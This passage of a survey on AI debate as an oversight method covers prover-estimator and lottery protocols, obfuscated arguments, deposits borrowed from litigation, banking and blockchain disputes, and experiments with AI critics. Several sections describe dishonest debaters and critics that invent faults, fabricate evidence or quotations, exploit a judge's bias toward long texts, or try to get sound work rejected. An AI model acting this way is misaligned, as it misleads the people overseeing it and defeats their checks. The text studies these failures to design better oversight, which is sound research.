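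The same post explores a way to catch a defender who is bluffing. In the RSA example, the defender claims to know that certain ranges contain no prime factor. The accuser could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the defender about the factors of the product. If the copy answers wrongly, the accuser can prove it. This works only if the accuser can invent problems that look like the disputed ones and whose answers it knows. That is impossible for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, where producing a solved example is as hard as solving the puzzle. A reader asked why the copy couldn't answer "I don't know". The reply was that such an answer would count against the defender only if the two problems were similarly hard, and that nobody knew how to formalize this usefully.

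### Putting a probability on every claim

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the accuser to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. The defender is the prover, and the accuser is the estimator, who expresses doubt as probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
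2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false among them.
3. The prover picks one subclaim to contest and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process continues until the claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

The estimator loses whatever the prover wins. The score after each split depends on how the estimator's old probability for the claim differs from the one that its new probabilities imply. The prover gains if the probability moved in the direction it predicted and loses if it moved the other way. Each round counts several times as much as the one before it, and the human verdict counts most. An estimator that lies for several rounds and then switches to the truth therefore loses more on the switch than it gained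 from the lies.

Suppose the prover has made an obfuscated argument in which one of ten subclaims is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't reliably predict whether the estimate for any given subclaim is too high or too low, so it gains nothing on average by contesting one.

An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. An argument that splits a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. This must hold however the errors are correlated. For example, if 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority. If those 17 errors fall on a random selection of the 66 supporting papers, the answer for each has a 26% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion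 is certain to change. So ρ is 66/17, or about 4.

The theorem has two parts. If the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and each split is ρ-stable, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρ^(*d* + 1)

against any estimator, where *d* is the number of splits. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(*d* + 1) + η,

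even if the splits are unstable and the subclaims are too hard for either side. The margin η can be as small as one likes, but a smaller margin requires a larger estimator.

With ρ = 4 and three splits, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/256, or about 0.0039 points. A prover that is right on only 90% of questions gets at most 0.0035 plus η. Training has to detect this difference, although the last round can be worth up to one point. If a debate's payoff typically varied by 0.1 through chance, it would take about 2,600 debates to show with reasonable confidence that an average of 1/256 is above zero, and about 100 times as many to distinguish 90% accuracy from 100%.

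The estimator's size grows with the length of the question and in proportion to *q*·2^(3*q*)·*d*²/η², where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. Halving η quadruples the size, but the number of subclaims has a much larger effect, because 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three subclaims and over 10^18 for 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that *q* is small, so the survey of 99 papers could not be handled as a single split.

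The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to find it in practice. It starts with uniform probabilities. Whenever the prover could use some test to tell these from the truth, the proof adjusts them to defeat that test, and a limited number of adjustments is enough. But every adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody can carry out this procedure in practice, and training would have to find the estimator some other way.

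### How cheap doubt defeats a fragile argument

Suppose a true conclusion needs all 20 of its subclaims, and the prover knows that they are all true. A dishonest estimator gives the conclusion a probability of zero. When the prover splits the claim, the estimator says that exactly one of the 20 subclaims is false and that it can't tell which. Each subclaim then keeps a probability of 95%, while the conclusion still gets zero. The estimator hasn't contradicted itself, so the prover gains nothing. (If the 20 doubts were independent, the conclusion would keep a probability of 36%.)

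The prover can contest a subclaim and correctly argue that 95% is too low. But if that subclaim also depends on 20 claims, the estimator can do the same again, giving a 5% chance that one of the 20 is false, which leaves each at 99.75%. After three splits, the judge confirms a claim that the estimator put at 99.9875%, and the prover wins 0.000125 points. With ρ = 4, a stable argument would have won at least 31 times as much.

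A dishonest prover would do almost as well. Suppose one of the 8,000 claims at the bottom of the argument is false, and the prover doesn't know which. The estimator can give the same probabilities, and this time they are well calibrated. The prover's average payoff is then zero, so a true argument earns only 0.000125 points more than an obfuscated one. Setting ρ at 20 would admit the true argument, but the guaranteed payoff after three splits would then be only 1/160,000.

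The estimator uses its probabilities to accuse the argument of containing an error without saying where, and under the protocol that accusation succeeds against any argument this fragile. It is harder to do this against a stable argument. To give the conclusion about the 99 papers a probability of zero, the estimator has to claim at least 17 errors among the 66 supporting papers. Its probabilities for those 66 can then average at most 74%, so an honest prover can pick a paper whose probability is off by 26 points.

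The 2025 version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that each claim is true given the ones before it. If exactly one of 20 claims is false and the first 19 are true, the last must be false, so its conditional probability is zero and the prover has an easy target. The corrected definition looks at each claim separately. Each then has a 95% chance of being true, so none stands out. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

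Mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense because one false lemma ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. For software, they suggest that the prover supply many tests, which together show that the code probably works even if the estimator doubts each one a little.

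### Choosing what to check by lottery

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in 2026 covers the same class of arguments, but the accuser no longer gives probabilities. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The accuser may object that the argument is too fragile, which a calculation can confirm. Otherwise, the protocol picks one subclaim at random, the defender splits it in turn, and this repeats until the protocol reaches a claim a human can judge.

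The calculation uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing the defender's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each subclaim is assigned a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this requirement. When the defender's answers are correct, it equals the stability ρ.

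If 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, every sensitive block includes at least 17 of the 66, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 4. If the conclusion needs all 99 papers, each paper is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 99.

In the lottery, a subclaim's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. This rule is what catches a liar. If the conclusion is false, some of the defender's answers must be wrong. Reversing exactly those answers would give the true conclusion, so they form a sensitive block, with a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. The lottery therefore picks a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The defender then has to defend a false subclaim, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After *d* splits, the judge is looking at a false claim with a probability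 of at least

1/ρ^*d*.

The accuser never has to know where the error is.

With ρ = 4 and three splits, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, and about 190 runs are enough to catch it with 95% probability. The full tree has 99^3, or 970,299, final claims. If every conclusion in the tree needed all 99 of its subclaims, a run might have only a 1 in 970,299 chance of catching a single hidden error. Catching it with 95% probability would then take about 2.9 million runs, so checking every final claim would be less work.

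The accuser gains nothing from false charges under these rules, because it can't allege that a particular step is wrong, and the calculation provides the evidence for any objection about fragility. An honest defender with a stable argument wins every run, but it has to answer all the subclaims in each split. In this example, that means 297 answers per run, though it can reuse many of them. The guarantee is also stronger than that of prover-estimator debate, because it holds for every question instead of on average, and the accuser's best strategy doesn't depend on the defender's.

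Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Any method that checks the tree with at most *m* human judgments, even with help from an honest accuser, rarely checks some sensitive block of final claims. Reversing the human answers in that block would change the right conclusion, but the method would detect the reversal with a probability of at most *m*/ρ^*d*. To be right 95% of the time with either set of answers, it needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* judgments, or 58 in the example with ρ = 4.

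The bound counts both the judge's own judgments and the accuser's predictions of human judgments. A judge could make only one judgment, as in doubly-efficient debate, but the accuser would then have to search the whole tree. A fragile argument requires a lot of searching, whether the judge or the accuser does it.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) criticizes debate for needing two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. Its protocols remove the accuser, so a single defender has to convince a judge who makes spot checks. If a conclusion would still hold with errors in 5% of the human answers behind it, the number of checks the judge needs is proportional to 1/0.05, or 20. Removing the accuser prevents false accusations, but the protocols can't verify conclusions that a few wrong answers could overturn. The paper cites a proof that no such method can work for all computations,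 because the judge has to check every answer when all of them matter.

They suggest making conclusions less fragile by asking a question in several ways, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with occasional slips but not with a mistake that everyone makes.

### What the proofs take for granted

Except for the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate, these protocols treat human judgment as an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, and they count that answer as the truth. Real judges make mistakes, and 190 runs give them as many chances to do so as 190 false charges would. If the mistakes are independent, a sound argument has a 95% chance of winning every run only if the judge errs in no more than about one in 3,700 checks.

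A more forgiving rule would count how many runs the defender loses. If the judge gets 2% of claims wrong, whether they are true or false, a sound argument loses 2% of its runs, while a false one that the lottery catches once in 64 tries loses about 3.5%. Telling these rates apart reliably would take over 1,200 runs and require knowing the judge's error rate beforehand.

Consistent errors are harder to deal with, because repetition doesn't reveal them. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post announcing that protocol, imagined judges who always find negatively worded claims improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and picks the one to contest, so it could exploit this bias. Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a much longer evaluation in which people judge every branch of an argument. If people are systematically biased, the long evaluation may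 already give unsafe results, and a faster version won't help. He called this a big issue but thought some protocols might be robust to some kinds of bias.

The proofs also assume that both sides agree on how the subclaims bear on the conclusion. Li and colleagues fix a rule in advance, such as "if most of the papers are correct and support the claim, the claim is true", and a person must be able to check that each split into subclaims follows it. A real accuser might accept all 99 papers and object that they studied the wrong people. This may be a good objection or an easy way to stall a sound argument, and the lottery can't determine which.

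Another reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and abilities, such as two copies of one model. A stronger prover could probably make arguments that a weaker estimator can't handle.

Finally, training has to reach the outcome that the theorems describe, which for prover-estimator debate is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The prover settles on a strategy, and the estimator finds its best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at this equilibrium the prover is right on more than 95% of questions, but only under strict conditions. With ρ = 4 and three splits, at most one question in 25,600 can lack a stable argument, and at most one in 25,600 can involve subclaims that the prover can't answer.

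Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such a pair. Both debaters were copies of a small open model with about a billion parameters, and they debated multiple-choice questions about long passages while larger models judged the final claims. The estimator learned in every round of training, and the prover in every fifth. Guan and Hou report that training consistently failed because the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what this kind of training can learn, not just the models' small size.

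One experiment with models this weak can't show that stronger ones would fail. Even without training, the estimator sometimes didn't give a valid probability. The experiment also provides little evidence about doubts that are easier to raise than to answer. Guan and Hou rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities instead of for beating the prover, so the reward gave it no incentive to invent doubts about true claims.

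### Whether obfuscation is still a problem

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the technical work had impressed her, but that it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples in the original post about obfuscation, because it rejects both obfuscated arguments and honest ones that are also long and fragile. She argued that it was always possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was telling the two kinds apart. Irving agreed with her assessment.

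That description of the theorems seems right. They do make progress on the other half of the problem by showing that an honest accuser can defeat an obfuscated argument with reasonable effort and without finding the flaw. They don't establish how many sound arguments a judge would lose in the process, because that depends on how often people and AI systems can support what they know with stable arguments.

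Barnes saw some hope that obfuscated arguments are hard to construct in practice, and that debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her trials might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But debaters probably can't find a short, stable argument for everything they know. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language only by reading texts in it may know that a translation is right without having any argument a person could follow.

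She also hoped for a protocol that could recognize when debaters would easily find a flaw if there were one. A mathematician may be able to tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, even if the full proof is long and depends on every step. If a judge could verify that the debaters have this kind of understanding, it could accept the proof and dismiss an accuser who can't name a bad step, but none of the protocols so far provides a way to verify it.

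Jacob Pfau suggested a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. In his test, two debaters see a proof in a textbook, and a judge who can't see it must decide whether the book uses one theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue from what would be natural in a textbook. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a dispute.

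The answer matters for plans to rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for some use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. According to a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), debate would give a model the right training incentives if researchers also had a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input and guarantees that training explores enough of the model's possible behaviour. Continued training during use would then make the model safe enough where individual mistakes do little harm. The safety case needs all its parts to hold, so it is itself a fragile argument.

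## Charging the accuser: lawsuits, bank reports and blockchain disputes

The lottery protocol stops false charges by barring the accuser from alleging that a particular step is wrong. Another remedy lets accusers allege anything but makes them pay when they are wrong. Barnes and Christiano's payments for choosing where a debate continues work this way. Economists have studied the same problem in lawsuits, where a plaintiff can file a claim cheaply and the defendant may have to spend a lot to answer it.

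### Why a hopeless lawsuit can pay

*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) explains why defendants pay to settle claims that both sides know are weak. In its example, a plaintiff has a 1% chance of winning $1,000 at trial. Filing the claim costs the plaintiff $25, and a trial would cost another $100. Since the expected winnings are only $10, the plaintiff would never go to trial. But the defendant must either spend $200 preparing a defence or lose the full $1,000 by default.

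Suppose the plaintiff offers to settle for $180. The defendant can pay that, spend $200 on a defence that makes the plaintiff give up, or lose $1,000. Settling is cheapest, so the defendant settles and the plaintiff profits by $155. Any plaintiff who wouldn't go to trial can do the same, however strong or weak the case, as long as filing costs less than both the defence and the sum at stake.

Something similar can happen in code review. If refuting a false accusation takes 20 minutes and a needless but harmless edit takes five, the programmer will probably make the edit. Nobody finds out that the accusation was false, so the reviewer seems more accurate than it is.

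Under a loser-pays rule, the losing side pays both sides' legal costs. A defendant who fights a hopeless claim gets the $200 back, so the plaintiff can't extract a settlement and has no reason to file. But the rule also discourages some plaintiffs with better cases. A plaintiff with a 20% chance of winning $1,000 would go to trial if each side paid its own costs, because the expected winnings of $200 exceed the $100 cost. The same plaintiff wouldn't sue under a loser-pays rule, because the 80% chance of owing $300 is an expected loss of $240, which is more than the expected winnings.

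Strong claims become more attractive when the loser pays both sides' costs. Rosenberg and Shavell describe a plaintiff who has a 70% chance of winning $300 and would have to spend $250 on a trial. If each side pays its own costs, this plaintiff would lose money on average by going to trial and can get at most $200 in a settlement. If the loser pays, a trial is worthwhile, and the defendant would settle for the full $300. Rosenberg and Shavell still decline to recommend the rule, because it affects every kind of claim and might increase litigation.

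They also described a protection that involves no penalty. A defendant facing 1,000 related suits might spend $20,000 once on the facts the suits share, then $50 on each suit. The average defence then costs $70, so a plaintiff can demand at most $70 instead of $200. In software, one thorough set of tests can likewise rebut many false accusations.

Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants make settlements unenforceable, which would force plaintiffs to go to trial or give up. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, objected that this would stop good claims too. For example, the plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 would have to give up.

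A plaintiff's threat to continue a lawsuit is more credible when the money is already spent. Rasmusen (1998) gives the example of a plaintiff whose lawyer is on salary and has nothing else to do. An AI reviewer on a flat subscription is in much the same position, because another accusation costs its operator nothing extra.

### Bank reports that warn of everything

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. They can be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to report money laundering, but not for reporting a lawful transfer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) showed how such fines can make the reports useless.

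In Takáts's model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction and learn whether it looks suspicious, though appearances are sometimes wrong. The government can't see the result, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

Suppose 5% of transactions are money laundering, and the bank's examination gives the right answer 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 transactions, 140 look suspicious, and 45 of those are laundering. If the bank reports only the suspicious ones, 32% of its reports are correct. If it reports all 1,000, 5% are correct, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

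The size of the fine for unreported laundering determines what the bank does. A transaction that looks innocent still has about a 0.6% chance of being laundering. Suppose the government learns the truth about one in five unreported transactions, and each report costs the bank $50. Once the fine exceeds about $43,000, the bank saves money by reporting every transaction. If examining a transaction costs $10, a fine below about $1,900 is too small to make the bank examine any. Only a fine between those amounts produces useful reports.

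Cheaper reporting can eliminate that range. If software cuts the cost of a report to $1, the bank will report selectively only if the fine is below $860, but it will examine transactions to decide which to report only if the fine is above about $1,130, so no fine achieves both. A fee of $5 per report would solve the problem in this example, because any fine between about $1,200 and $5,200 would then work. Takáts recommended such fees along with lower fines, and suggested that the government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole.

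He also concluded that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The greater harm will lead the government to investigate more, so a bank that fails to report is already more likely to be caught.

The evidence for the model is mixed. The number of reports from US banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. Takáts found this consistent with the model, but national totals can't show whether the extra reports hindered prosecutors or prosecutors had other priorities. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections in Italy led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. More pressure can therefore be useful, at least when banks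 had been reporting too little.

An AI critic that loses points for missed faults but not for false charges has the same incentives as the bank, and producing a report takes it almost no effort. The best way to avoid the penalty is to flag every step. After an accident, developers may be tempted to increase the penalty for missed faults, but this gives the critic even more reason to flag everything. To make it selective, they also have to penalize false charges.

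### How large a deposit has to be

One such penalty is a deposit that the accuser loses if the judge rejects the charge. Let *p* be the chance that the judge upholds the charge, *W* the reward if that happens, *D* the deposit and *c* the cost of making the charge. On average, making the charge pays if

*pW* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *c* > 0.

The loser-pays rule has nearly the same form, with both sides' legal costs in place of the deposit.

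Suppose that an upheld charge earns $100, making one costs $1, and the judge upholds 5% of false charges. Without a deposit, each false charge earns $4 on average, so an accuser who makes 1,000 of them can expect $4,000. A deposit removes the profit if

*D* > (*pW* − *c*)/(1 − *p*) = (5 − 1)/0.95 ≈ 4.2.

If the judge upholds true charges 90% of the time, an accuser still earns about $89 on average for making one, so a small deposit can have a large effect.

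This deposit may be too low if the accuser can learn which false charges tend to succeed. If the judge upholds 30% of the most persuasive false charges, the deposit has to exceed $41, and if the judge upholds half of them, it has to exceed $98. If the judge upholds false charges as often as true ones, no deposit can discourage false charges without also discouraging true ones.

Larger deposits also discourage true charges that the accuser isn't sure about. The inequality can be rearranged to show that a charge is worth making only if

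*p* > (*D* + *c*)/(*W* + *D*).

A deposit of $100 sets this threshold at just over 50%. A reviewer who thinks there is a 40% chance that a function leaks passwords would keep quiet, even though a short check might prevent a disaster. In the earlier code review example, a finding was worth reporting if it was more than about 23% likely to be correct. With a reliable judge, a deposit of about $29 would set the same threshold. Accusations of very serious faults need a larger reward or a smaller deposit.

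Removing the profit doesn't stop an accuser who wants to do harm. With a deposit of $4.20, false charges cost the accuser almost nothing on average, while the defender may spend $20 worth of time answering each one. With a deposit of $100, the accuser loses about $91 per false charge, and the forfeited money can compensate the defender. The deposit needed therefore depends on how much an attacker is willing to lose, which designers of blockchain systems have studied in detail.

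### Settling a computation one step at a time

A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together, and running large computations on it is expensive. Networks such as Arbitrum therefore process transactions elsewhere and post the results to the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum accepts a result if nobody disputes it within about a week. A thief could use a false result to withdraw other people's money, and a false challenge could delay everyone's withdrawals.

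Disputes follow a method that computer scientists call refereed delegation, in which a referee with little computing power decides which of several parties has reported the result of a long computation correctly. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, describe a dispute between Daria, who posted a result, and Charlie, who challenges it:

1. Daria posts the state of the computation at its halfway point.
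2. Charlie picks the half that he says contains the error.
3. They repeat this until a single step is left.
4. Daria has to prove that this step is correct, and Ethereum checks the proof.

The loser forfeits a deposit. Each side also has a clock, as in chess, and loses if its time runs out. It takes only 69 halvings to narrow a dispute over 2^69 steps, the maximum on Arbitrum, to a single step.

This procedure closely resembles debate, but the conditions are much easier. Every step has an exact meaning, so neither side can exploit ambiguity as the physics debaters did. Obfuscated arguments don't arise, because an honest party can find the error by running the computation. The referee can check the last step mechanically.

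The clocks also let attackers win by keeping the honest party's answers off Ethereum until time runs out. *BoLD* therefore allows about a week for such interference. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) examines attackers who buy up the space in Ethereum's blocks. To keep out one answer, they have to buy about 59 times as much space as the answer needs, and at a higher price.

### When there are thousands of false challengers

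An honest party can win every dispute and still run out of money or time. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) explains how this can happen when an attacker enters under thousands of names. If the disputes run one after another, the attacker may delay the result indefinitely. If they run at the same time, the honest party needs enough money and computing power to fight them all.

Arbitrum's original protocol allowed each party one dispute at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this by entering one party that supports a false result and many others that support the correct one. The others then deliberately lose to the first as slowly as they can. Ten fake parties could delay the result by about 20 weeks. Because of this attack, Arbitrum let only approved parties take part.

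Newer protocols make each party commit at the start to every intermediate state as well as the final result. A party that commits to the correct states can't later lose the dispute on purpose by giving wrong answers about them. Any honest party can also take over the defence from another.

Nehab and colleagues propose a tournament protocol called Dave. It puts claims into small groups, where false claims compete with each other as well as with the honest one. With the settings they recommend, a claim drops out once it fails to win its group 21 times. It gets this many chances because an attacker may have blocked the honest party's answers. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of false claims.

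Arbitrum's new protocol, BoLD, has the honest side answer all false claims at once, so a dispute ends within a fixed time. Arbitrum introduced it on its main network on 12 February 2025. Nehab and colleagues compared the two designs and an older tournament called PRT, assuming an attacker willing to lose 3 million ether, Ethereum's currency. The last column is derived from their figures.

| Protocol | Honest side's deposit (ether) | Honest side's expenses (ether) | Delay | Attacker's spending per ether of defence |
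|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks | 300,000 |
| PRT, one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks | 1,500,000 |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week | 750 |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week | about 6.4 |

These calculations concern hypothetical attacks. The honest side gets its money back after winning, but it must have the money to begin with. Arbitrum uses the three-level version, which narrows a dispute in stages to save computation. Nehab and colleagues object that an attacker with about 6.5 times as much money as the defenders could exhaust their funds and win.

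Arbitrum gives almost the same ratio, $6.46 of attack for every $1 of defence. It recommends deposits of 3,600 ether for posting a result and 555 and 79 ether for disputes at the finer levels. A ratio of 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ether, worth $2.56 billion at the time of the calculation. A deposit that large would probably keep honest people out too, even though they can pool their money.

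Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, worked out the best deposit for one-level BoLD, which he helped design. If the attacker has a budget *T*, each false claim requires a deposit *B*, and refuting one costs *P*, then the honest side needs at most

(*T*/*B*) × *P* + *B*.

A small deposit lets in many false claims, but a large one is itself a burden on the honest side. The total the honest side needs is lowest, at 2√(*TP*), when the deposit *B* is √(*TP*). If the attacker's budget *T* is 3 million ether and *P* is 1.3, the best deposit is about 2,000 ether and the honest side needs about 4,000. If the attacker's budget grows 100 times, the honest side needs only 10 times as much.

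Shoup accepted that Dave makes defending a result cheaper, but argued that its small deposit also makes delays cheap. For 3 ether, an attacker can add 1.75 days to a dispute without blocking anyone's answers. If everyone wanted to withdraw their money from Arbitrum at once, that delay would cost them about 200 ether in lost interest. In reply to a reader, Shoup calculated that it would cost only about 1.4 ether under ordinary conditions. The deposit can therefore be more than adequate most of the time but far too small during a mass withdrawal.

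He also considered deposits that rise with every claim, so the tenth is ten times the first. With *P* at 1.3, an attacker would have to deposit about 6,500 ether to make 100 false claims. An honest party that arrived last would need about 260 ether in total.

The honest side can also answer all the challengers at once by posting a mathematical proof of the entire result, which Shoup estimates would cost up to 0.8 ether. In his combined design, the proof becomes cheaper than fighting separate disputes at about ten false claims, and the defence never needs more than 1.8 ether, however many challengers there are. Additional false claims therefore do almost no harm, as with a shared defence against 1,000 lawsuits.

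*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes a way to fight many challengers without a large fund. The defender starts with a few disputes and uses the rewards from winning them to pay for about twice as many in the next round. A defender who starts with one dispute could deal with 1,023 challengers in ten rounds.

### Deposits for AI accusers

Blockchain designers can treat a large number of claims as suspicious because an honest party needs to make only one. But an honest code reviewer may find 30 bugs in the same program and need to make a separate accusation for each. A deposit that rises with every accusation would be hardest on the reviewer that finds the most bugs. It would be better to return the deposit whenever the judge upholds an accusation, and to raise it only after the judge rejects one.

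Most AI work also can't be reduced to a step that a computer can check. *Accord* (2026) describes a blockchain system for less exact disputes, in which paid jurors decide questions such as whether a freelance developer delivered the agreed work. In its example, the client and the developer disagree over 2,000 digital dollars, and a ruling takes about four days. An attacker can control the ruling by acquiring a majority of the jurors' stakes or bribing jurors. The cost of the cheaper attack limits how valuable a dispute the system can safely handle. An AI accuser that can find arguments that fool the judge might not have to bribe anyone, and the limit may then be very low.

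Deposits, like the payments for choosing where a debate continues, do little to separate liars from honest accusers who can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. A deposit large enough to deter the liars will usually deter the honest accusers too, and the obfuscated argument will go unchallenged.

An AI model has no money of its own, so its deposit is usually points that it loses during training, which can teach it to make fewer false charges. After training, losing points no longer affects what the model does. Its operator could put up real money, for example by paying a fee for each rejected bug report, and would then have a reason to improve the model. But the fees wouldn't deter an operator who could afford them and wanted to slow down a competitor.

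The hardest case is a model that tries to get sound work rejected regardless of its score. It can go on losing points forever, whereas a blockchain attacker who ignores losses eventually runs out of ether. The overseer would have to impose a limit, for example by ignoring the accuser after ten rejected charges. Even then, if the judge wrongly upholds 2% of false charges and the errors are independent, the model would have about an 18% chance of getting a sound piece of work rejected.

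## Experiments in which AI systems face false challenges

That 18% depends on an assumed error rate, but experiments with AI models can measure actual rates. Researchers pick questions with known answers, challenge a correct answer and count how often the challenge succeeds. It can succeed because the judge upholds the false charge or because the defender withdraws the correct answer.

### Debates before a weaker judge

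The first successful experiments with AI debaters, like the trials with New York University's debaters, hid a text from the judge, and the judge did better with debate than with a single adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate helped much less when the judge could see everything. Early comparisons with a single adviser also overstated debate's advantage. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one early experiment believed the adviser about 90% of the time. Later work with a better-calibrated judge still found that debate was the only method in which stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

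Elasky and colleagues let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For three of the five pairs of models they tried, adding the critic led to a 7 to 16 point increase in a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before.

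This is good news for debate, but it reveals little about false charges because the critic was free to agree. When critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions instead of inventing faults in right ones. That may also be why removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, since a defender has little to rebut when false charges are rare.

The two pairs that didn't benefit are more worrying. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Elasky and colleagues measured how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself. It had done so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A judge that merely repeats the critic's opinion will uphold a false charge as readily as a true one.

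Human judges may gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each making three statements of up to 100 words. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were more accurate after a debate than human judges were, at 78.5% compared with 70.1%.

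### A critic that can search harder or write more

Carro and colleagues gave both sides the same space, as most debate experiments do. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, instead increased the critic's effort and kept the solver's the same. The instructions forbade the critic to concede, so it had to make a false charge whenever a solution was correct. For each solution, the team generated 50 critiques with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used a smaller model as the judge to score them. It then compared a critic that submits a random critique with one that submits the most damaging of ten.

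The extra effort made almost no difference to how often the judge's top-rated solution was correct. But this measure can miss wrongful rejections. Suppose the critic lowers the judge's confidence in a correct solution from 90% to 40%, and in a wrong one from 60% to 10%. The correct solution still ranks first, even though the judge now rates both as probably wrong. Arcadia knows which solutions were correct, so it could calculate the rate of wrongful rejections from its existing scores.

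One of its published examples suggests that the rate could be high. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a network. The critic tested a network with a central point and two others attached, and claimed that the program returned 6 when the right answer was 4. The judge then gave the program no chance of being correct.

The right answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first point, one to return and three more on average to reach the other. The judge was right that the program was wrong, but it relied on false evidence. It would probably have accepted an equally false number against a correct program, so a witness protects the defender only if somebody checks it.

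False charges can also damage the critic's credibility, even if it has paid no deposit, at least when its mistakes are obvious. Arcadia's critics had no private space to think, so they often listed several supposed flaws and took them back before finding a real one, and by then the judge was suspicious.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. Solvers in the main experiment correctly solved about two thirds to three quarters of the problems, so the judge in the early runs probably rejected many correct solutions. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. The researchers attribute the problem to the judge's bias toward long texts, but they give no figures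 for the early runs, and the longer critiques may also have contained more accusations.

They also varied the judge's effort. When they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its answer to under fifty words, the critic began to make up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then made the verdicts more reliable, but it didn't help with the normal judge. The solver's reply may therefore matter most when the judge has little time. The published score combines wrongful rejections with wrongful acceptances, so it doesn't show how many correct solutions the reply saved from rejection.

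### Correct answers that models give up

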